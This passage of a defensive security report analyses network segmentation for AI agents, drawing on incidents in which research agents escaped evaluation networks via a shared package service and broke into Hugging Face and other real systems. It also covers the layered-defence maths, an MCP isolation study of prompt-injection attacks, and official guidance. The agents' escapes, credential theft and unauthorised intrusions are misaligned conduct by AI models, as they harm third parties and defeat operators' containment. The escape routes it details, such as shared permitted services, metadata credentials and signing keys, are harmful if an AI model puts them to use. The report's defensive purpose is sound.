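Network separation is most effective at the first stage. If the package service had not been able to reach the internet, these agents would have had no path to Hugging Face. But only OpenAI could have made that change. Hugging Face has to accept uploads from strangers, so it had to limit what an attacker could do after taking over a worker.

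The case for identity and credential custody is stronger inside Hugging Face. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) traces the intrusion step by step and finds that the agents rarely needed another software flaw after running code on the first worker. They mostly used valid credentials and permissions that Hugging Face had already granted. Encrypting the secrets on disk made no difference, because the control interface decrypts them for any caller with permission to read them.

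According to the same analysis, the stolen secrets included a signing key that the agents could use to issue their own valid identity tokens. Keeping that key in a separate signing service would have prevented its theft, but an attacker who took over a program allowed to request any signature could still have gotten false tokens signed. trackr.live therefore recommends that the service check each token's claims before signing it.

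Network separation would only partly have protected the cluster secrets, because the control interface seems to have had a public address as well as an internal one. Delinea reports that the agents probed both addresses and that someone used the machine's credentials from two outside hosting providers. The Capital One intruder had also stolen credentials and used them from another location. Blocking the worker's route to the control interface would have helped only if the interface had also refused connections from the internet.

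Blocking the metadata service might not have been enough either. In Delinea's account, the agents took over a machine and read the secrets with tokens obtained through the machine's identity. OpenAI reports that one agent used the worker's own token to read the connector's credential. If that token already had the necessary permission, the agents could have reached the other clusters without the metadata service.

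Address checks did not stop the agents for long at any stage, although the one at Hugging Face worked as designed. It blocked the agents from fetching a forbidden address, but they found something almost as useful on the same machine.

### Two layers with the same exception

OpenAI concludes that organizations should protect against each threat with several independent controls. How much a second layer helps depends heavily on that independence. If two layers each fail against 5% of serious attempts and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attempts.

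Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a stolen administrator credential, defeats both layers 2% of the time, and that each still fails independently 5% of the time otherwise. The chance that both fail is:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 2.2%

That is about nine times as high. All these figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real rates.

Improving each layer separately helps very little in the second case. Reducing each layer's own failure rate from 5% to 1% would lower the total only from 2.2% to about 2.0%. Reducing the shared cause from 2% to 0.5% would lower the total to about 0.75%, even with the layers unchanged.

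The package service was a shared cause of this kind. OpenAI's sandbox and its outbound rules were different mechanisms, and the rules did stop an agent that had taken over its virtual machine. But both allowed connections to the package service, so a third firewall with the same exception would not have helped. OpenAI's two new layers will also have to allow connections to the cached internet service, so the security of that service matters as much as the number of layers around it.

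At Hugging Face, the VPN, the boundaries between clusters and the access rules for source code were separate protections, but they shared a cause of failure because the keys to get past them were stored together in one object with 136 keys.

The example company can look for shared causes in the same way. Its refund proxy and its network rules protect the secrets store independently only if the proxy can't change the rules. If one administrator account manages both and its password is in the store, an attacker who reads the store can defeat both. The company should keep the credentials that change network rules where neither the tool servers nor their proxies can reach them.

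### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, but they did not have to get past a working network boundary first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes their internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment. As in the OpenAI incident, the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

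After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents, or about one in 47,000 runs. This rate can't be used to estimate how often models escape, because the count doesn't show how many of the runs had an open route or gave the model a reason to use it.

The first review also missed a batch of transcripts. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic found the batch in August while preparing material for METR, and that it contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. An open route can therefore go unnoticed for months, even at a company that keeps full records. The same partner had built all four evaluations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

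An agent whose target is blocked or missing can attack other systems instead. In a case reported in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), an internal research model couldn't reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into a real company's application. Encouragingly, during part of the run, the model recognized that it was in an account unrelated to the exercise and stopped its attack, but only after it had reached someone else's system.

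Anthropic responded by pausing some of its training. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also reassigned some teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work.

A simple connection test before each evaluation would probably have caught the partner's mistake. OpenAI's network would have passed the same test, because a container could get a package but could not open a website directly, as OpenAI intended. To find OpenAI's problem, testers would have had to check what else the package service could be made to contact.

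### Did separation fail, or was it incomplete?

Some engineers take the OpenAI incident as evidence that agents this capable will get through any boundary that still lets them do useful work. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a post by a container specialist, argues that everything that can be exploited will be, and that containers are not a secure boundary because the kernel they share has flaws. OpenAI's report supports the point about containers, since on 19 July agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape one and take over the machine it ran on.

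Horatau instead calls the incident a classic design failure. OpenAI isolated the agents from each other and from the internet, then gave them all access to a shared service that was connected to the internet. On this view, the shared service left a gap in the separation, and the agents used it.

The evidence fits Horatau's reading better. OpenAI's outbound rules stopped a direct connection from an agent that already controlled its virtual machine, and both reported attempts to contact Hugging Face's production database timed out. The known exits from OpenAI's network went through services the agents had permission to use. The agents repeatedly broke software, but no published example shows them crossing a network boundary where no permitted system provided a route.

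Pessimists can fairly object that this explanation is too easy, because after any escape an investigator can find the path the agent used and call the separation incomplete. A useful agent always needs some permitted services, and those services run software with undiscovered flaws. If every real network is incompletely separated, operators gain little from knowing that complete separation would have contained the agent.

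Operators can make the disagreement testable by listing, before the test, every system each agent could reach, including those it could reach by taking over a permitted service. If an agent reaches a listed system, the separation was incomplete in a place the operator already knew about. If it reaches an unlisted system, either the operator mapped the network incorrectly or the enforcement failed.

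OpenAI plans to have its own agents attack its research network continuously, but its report includes no results from the rebuilt network. In a useful test, testers would run agents without safeguards in a copy of that network, with long periods to work and some impossible tasks. They would put harmless decoy systems outside the boundary and record every connection that reached one. They would also switch off each of the two layers in turn to measure how often the remaining one fails. At the illustrative rates above, 1,000 attempts would produce two or three escapes if the layers failed independently and about 22 if they had the shared cause.

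These counts would mean little if agents could share discoveries, because one flaw could then produce hundreds of escapes. Testers should restore the network after each attempt and repair every flaw an agent uses before the next one. The time from each repair to the next escape may then be the most informative result. In July it was less than two days. If the rebuilt network held for months against newer and stronger agents, that would be good evidence that OpenAI had removed the path. If agents kept finding a new way out within days of each repair, that would favor the pessimists' view.

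## Is the separation worth its cost in maintenance and lost function?

Even a network that would have contained OpenAI's agents in July may not be worth having if the company's assistant can't do its job on it. Agents are useful largely because they can combine information from many systems. An employee who asks why a refund failed may need the agent to read the ticket, look up the payment, and check the build console for a recent change to the refund software. The company's rules block every tool server from the build console, so the agent can't find out that such a change caused the failure. Anthropic reports that the broad access its developers now give Claude has made them more productive.

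The destinations a tool needs also change. A supplier may move its service to a new address, or a new version of a tool may call a service that the old one didn't. A default-deny rule then blocks the tool's connection until someone updates the allowlist.

When a connection is blocked, people may not recognize the cause. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* describes a program that runs coding agents behind an allowlist. A request to a forbidden site times out, just as it would if the site were down. The employee reports a broken tool, a developer looks for a bug that doesn't exist, and an operator under pressure may eventually allow all connections.

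### Who maintains the list

Better error messages reduce this burden. When the firewall around GitHub's Copilot coding agent blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the agent's proposed code change that shows the blocked address and the command that tried to contact it. Claude Desktop does not follow redirects from tool servers that an organization manages, and Anthropic's connection test shows this as the reason when such a server doesn't connect.

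Someone has to decide which addresses an agent may contact. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April that an organization can keep one allowlist for all its projects and decide whether project administrators may add entries. A central list saves repeated work, but if only a few people can change it, every new dependency has to wait for them. By default, GitHub lets project administrators add entries and combines them with the central list, so a project may be able to contact many more destinations than the security team approved.

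Copilot's firewall applies only to programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not to MCP servers. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels*, which covers tool servers inside a customer's private network, also appears to leave the customer to restrict those servers' network access. A company that buys an agent with a built-in firewall may therefore still have to write and maintain the rules for its tool servers.

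### What Anthropic gained and lost

Separation can also let an agent do more. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, which let the agent work longer without waiting for a person. Anthropic also offers a ready-made container in which the agent can run unattended. The 84% figure measures prompts, not finished tasks, so it doesn't show how often the network limits blocked something useful.

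The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and any failure at startup made the product unusable. Anthropic later moved the part that manages the conversation onto the user's computer and kept code execution inside the virtual machine.

The virtual machine that contained Claude also kept out endpoint detection software, which watches a company's computers for signs of intrusion, and corporate security teams asked why. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. Cowork sessions now run in Anthropic's cloud by default, where, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, endpoint software can't observe them either. Losing live monitoring matters because separation doesn't prevent misuse of permitted connections, and monitoring is one of the few ways to notice it.

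### Local MCP servers outside the virtual machine

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some had to work with other programs on the computer. The servers had also been harder to audit inside the virtual machine, and updates to it caused problems with the software the servers depended on.

Outside the virtual machine, a flawed or malicious server can try to connect to local services that have no password, and to the company's internal systems if the computer is on the office network. It may also read files it could not reach from inside the virtual machine, such as stored cloud credentials. Anthropic says that a permission system in the application enforces the organization's egress settings in local sessions. Such a system can refuse a tool call, but a server that runs as a separate program may still open connections directly, so operators should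 test whether the settings restrict it. One security benefit of moving the servers out of the virtual machine is that endpoint software can presumably monitor them like any other program.

Cloud sessions don't run local MCP servers, and their sandboxes can't contact private addresses or metadata services. However, a cloud session can send requests to the Claude Desktop app on the user's computer. Anthropic writes that if an administrator disables local MCP servers in the app, cloud sessions can use only file tools limited to connected folders. This implies that a cloud session can otherwise use local servers, which would give it an indirect path to systems its own sandbox can't contact.

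Administrators can close that path by disabling local MCP servers and desktop extensions on managed computers, but users then lose those tools. Moving a server out of the virtual machine makes sense if the server has to query a database on the same laptop. A page fetcher doesn't need that access, so a company could keep it in an isolated container.

### What the isolation study measured

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) measured attack success and task completion at three levels of isolation between MCP servers. With no isolation, which is MCP's default, output from one server can influence calls to any other. The middle level requires the user to approve data flows between servers, and the strict level forbids them.

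| Isolation between servers | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User approves each flow | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Strict | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user for approval lowered attack success by 29.6 percentage points and task completion by 6.8. Compared with asking the user, strict isolation lowered attack success by another 23.0 points and task completion by another 25.6. Asking the user looks like the best tradeoff, but it depends on people reading what they approve, and Claude Code's users approved about 93% of their prompts. Attacks still succeeded 47.2% of the time when the model was only instructed not to pass data between servers without confirmation. The experiments used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, so attacks would probably succeed less often against current models.

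The study restricted the information that servers could pass to each other through the model, not the network routes between them. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to find an order number in a ticket and refund the order. The ticket server returns the number to the model, which passes it to the refund server. Strict isolation would block this. Network separation would allow it, because the two servers never connect to each other, but it would also let an instruction hidden in the ticket influence the refund call. Network separation therefore probably blocks fewer legitimate tasks than strict isolation, but also stops fewer of the attacks in this study.

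### What official and industry guidance recommends

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends "isolation and segmentation to limit blast radius of agent failure scenarios", where the blast radius is the damage a failure can do. It also advises organizations to separate high-risk agents from the rest and to run agents where they can't alter logs.

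The agencies don't specify which connections to block, but they give an example much like the company's. In it, an attacker takes over a component used by a support-ticket agent and moves through a poorly segmented network to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies also warn that an outdated allowlist can give agents access nobody intended, so operators need to remove old entries as well as add new ones. They list network egress among the actions that may need human approval. Approving every outgoing request would soon tire people out, but approving each new destination might be practical. The agencies advise organizations to put "risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature.

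The US National Security Agency, one of the six, is more specific in its own guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). It says that if a server doesn't need internal networks, "those access paths should be explicitly denied at runtime". For connections to outside services, it recommends "a filtering outgoing proxy" with specific addresses and access methods. This is close to the company's design.

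The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* in 2026, and its contributors include staff of Anthropic, Google and IBM. The paper lists "insufficient network segmentation" as a weakness of MCP deployments and notes that the protocol doesn't require segmentation. It recommends that servers that open files, run commands or make network connections "should always run in a sandbox".

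The NSA and the Coalition for Secure AI seem to disagree about local servers. The NSA advises organizations that process private data to prefer a local instance, to reduce the risk of leaks. The Coalition writes that running everything on one computer "trades network segmentation and centralized security controls for simplicity", which may be inadequate for sensitive data. A company can follow both by running the server in a separate network segment on its own infrastructure instead of on employees' laptops.

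NIST has not yet published network provisions for agents. It is preparing overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated in October 2026, still lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases. ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI.) The outline in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) covers predictive AI, not agents. NIST has also promised research and guidelines through its AI Agent Standards Initiative. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists an agent-specific overlay and a deterministic enforcement layer among the most repeated requests from organizations that responded to NIST's call for comments.

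None of these texts is binding. The government agencies offer recommendations, NIST describes its overlays as guidelines, and the industry paper is marked as a draft. A regulator or a customer's contract could still require some of these measures.

### An order of adoption

A company that can't do everything at once should start with the rules that prevent the most damage and break the least.

The operator should first block every tool server from contacting the metadata service and administrative endpoints. Few tools need them, their addresses rarely change, and the operator can write these rules before finding out what else each tool uses. The possible damage is also severe, since both the Capital One intruder and the agents at Hugging Face got credentials from a metadata service. A tool that gets its cloud role credential from the metadata service will need an exception or another source.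 NSA recommends scanning the network for unapproved MCP servers, which helps at this stage because the operator can't write rules for servers it doesn't know about.

These first rules block access only to the systems they name, so any console the operator forgets stays reachable. Default-deny egress rules for each server block those too, and they separate the servers from one another. They come second because someone has to find out what each tool needs to reach and keep that list current. The fetch server is a good place to begin, since it reads text from strangers and needs no internal systems. New servers are easier to restrict than old ones because nobody relies on them yet. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving new agents little access at first and expanding it gradually.

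Proxies that decrypt and inspect requests are the last control to add. They can stop some leaks through approved services, but they need certificates that may break tools, and they become valuable targets. NSA cautions that security proxies designed for MCP are limited and still maturing. Anthropic found its established isolation software dependable, but the allowlist proxy it had built itself failed. Egress rules also have to come before a proxy, because a compromised server can bypass the proxy if it has any other route out. However, a server that handles confidential data and has to use a public platform may need an inspecting proxy from the start.

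### The missing measurements

Operators have published little evidence on whether segmentation is worth the maintenance and lost function. The most useful figures would be how many legitimate calls the rules block, how many hours people spend maintaining them, and how many incidents they keep from spreading.

GitHub could estimate how often legitimate connections are blocked by using its warnings to count how often developers later allowed a blocked address. Companies could track maintenance by recording the hours spent on each rule change. Contained incidents are harder to count because a denied connection may come from an attacker or an ordinary bug. Investigators would have to look for cases in which someone had taken over an agent or server and then failed to reach another system.

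To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the company spends 72 hours a year maintaining rules for its three servers and loses another 48 hours to blocked tasks. At $100 an hour, the separation costs $12,000 a year. If it has a 1% chance each year of preventing a serious incident, it pays for itself when such an incident would cost more than $1.2 million. If the chance is 0.1%, the threshold rises to $12 million.

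The first step, blocking the metadata service and administrative endpoints, is much easier to justify. If it takes five hours a year, it costs $500. Even if it prevents only half as many incidents as full separation does in the 1% case, it pays for itself when an incident would cost more than $100,000.
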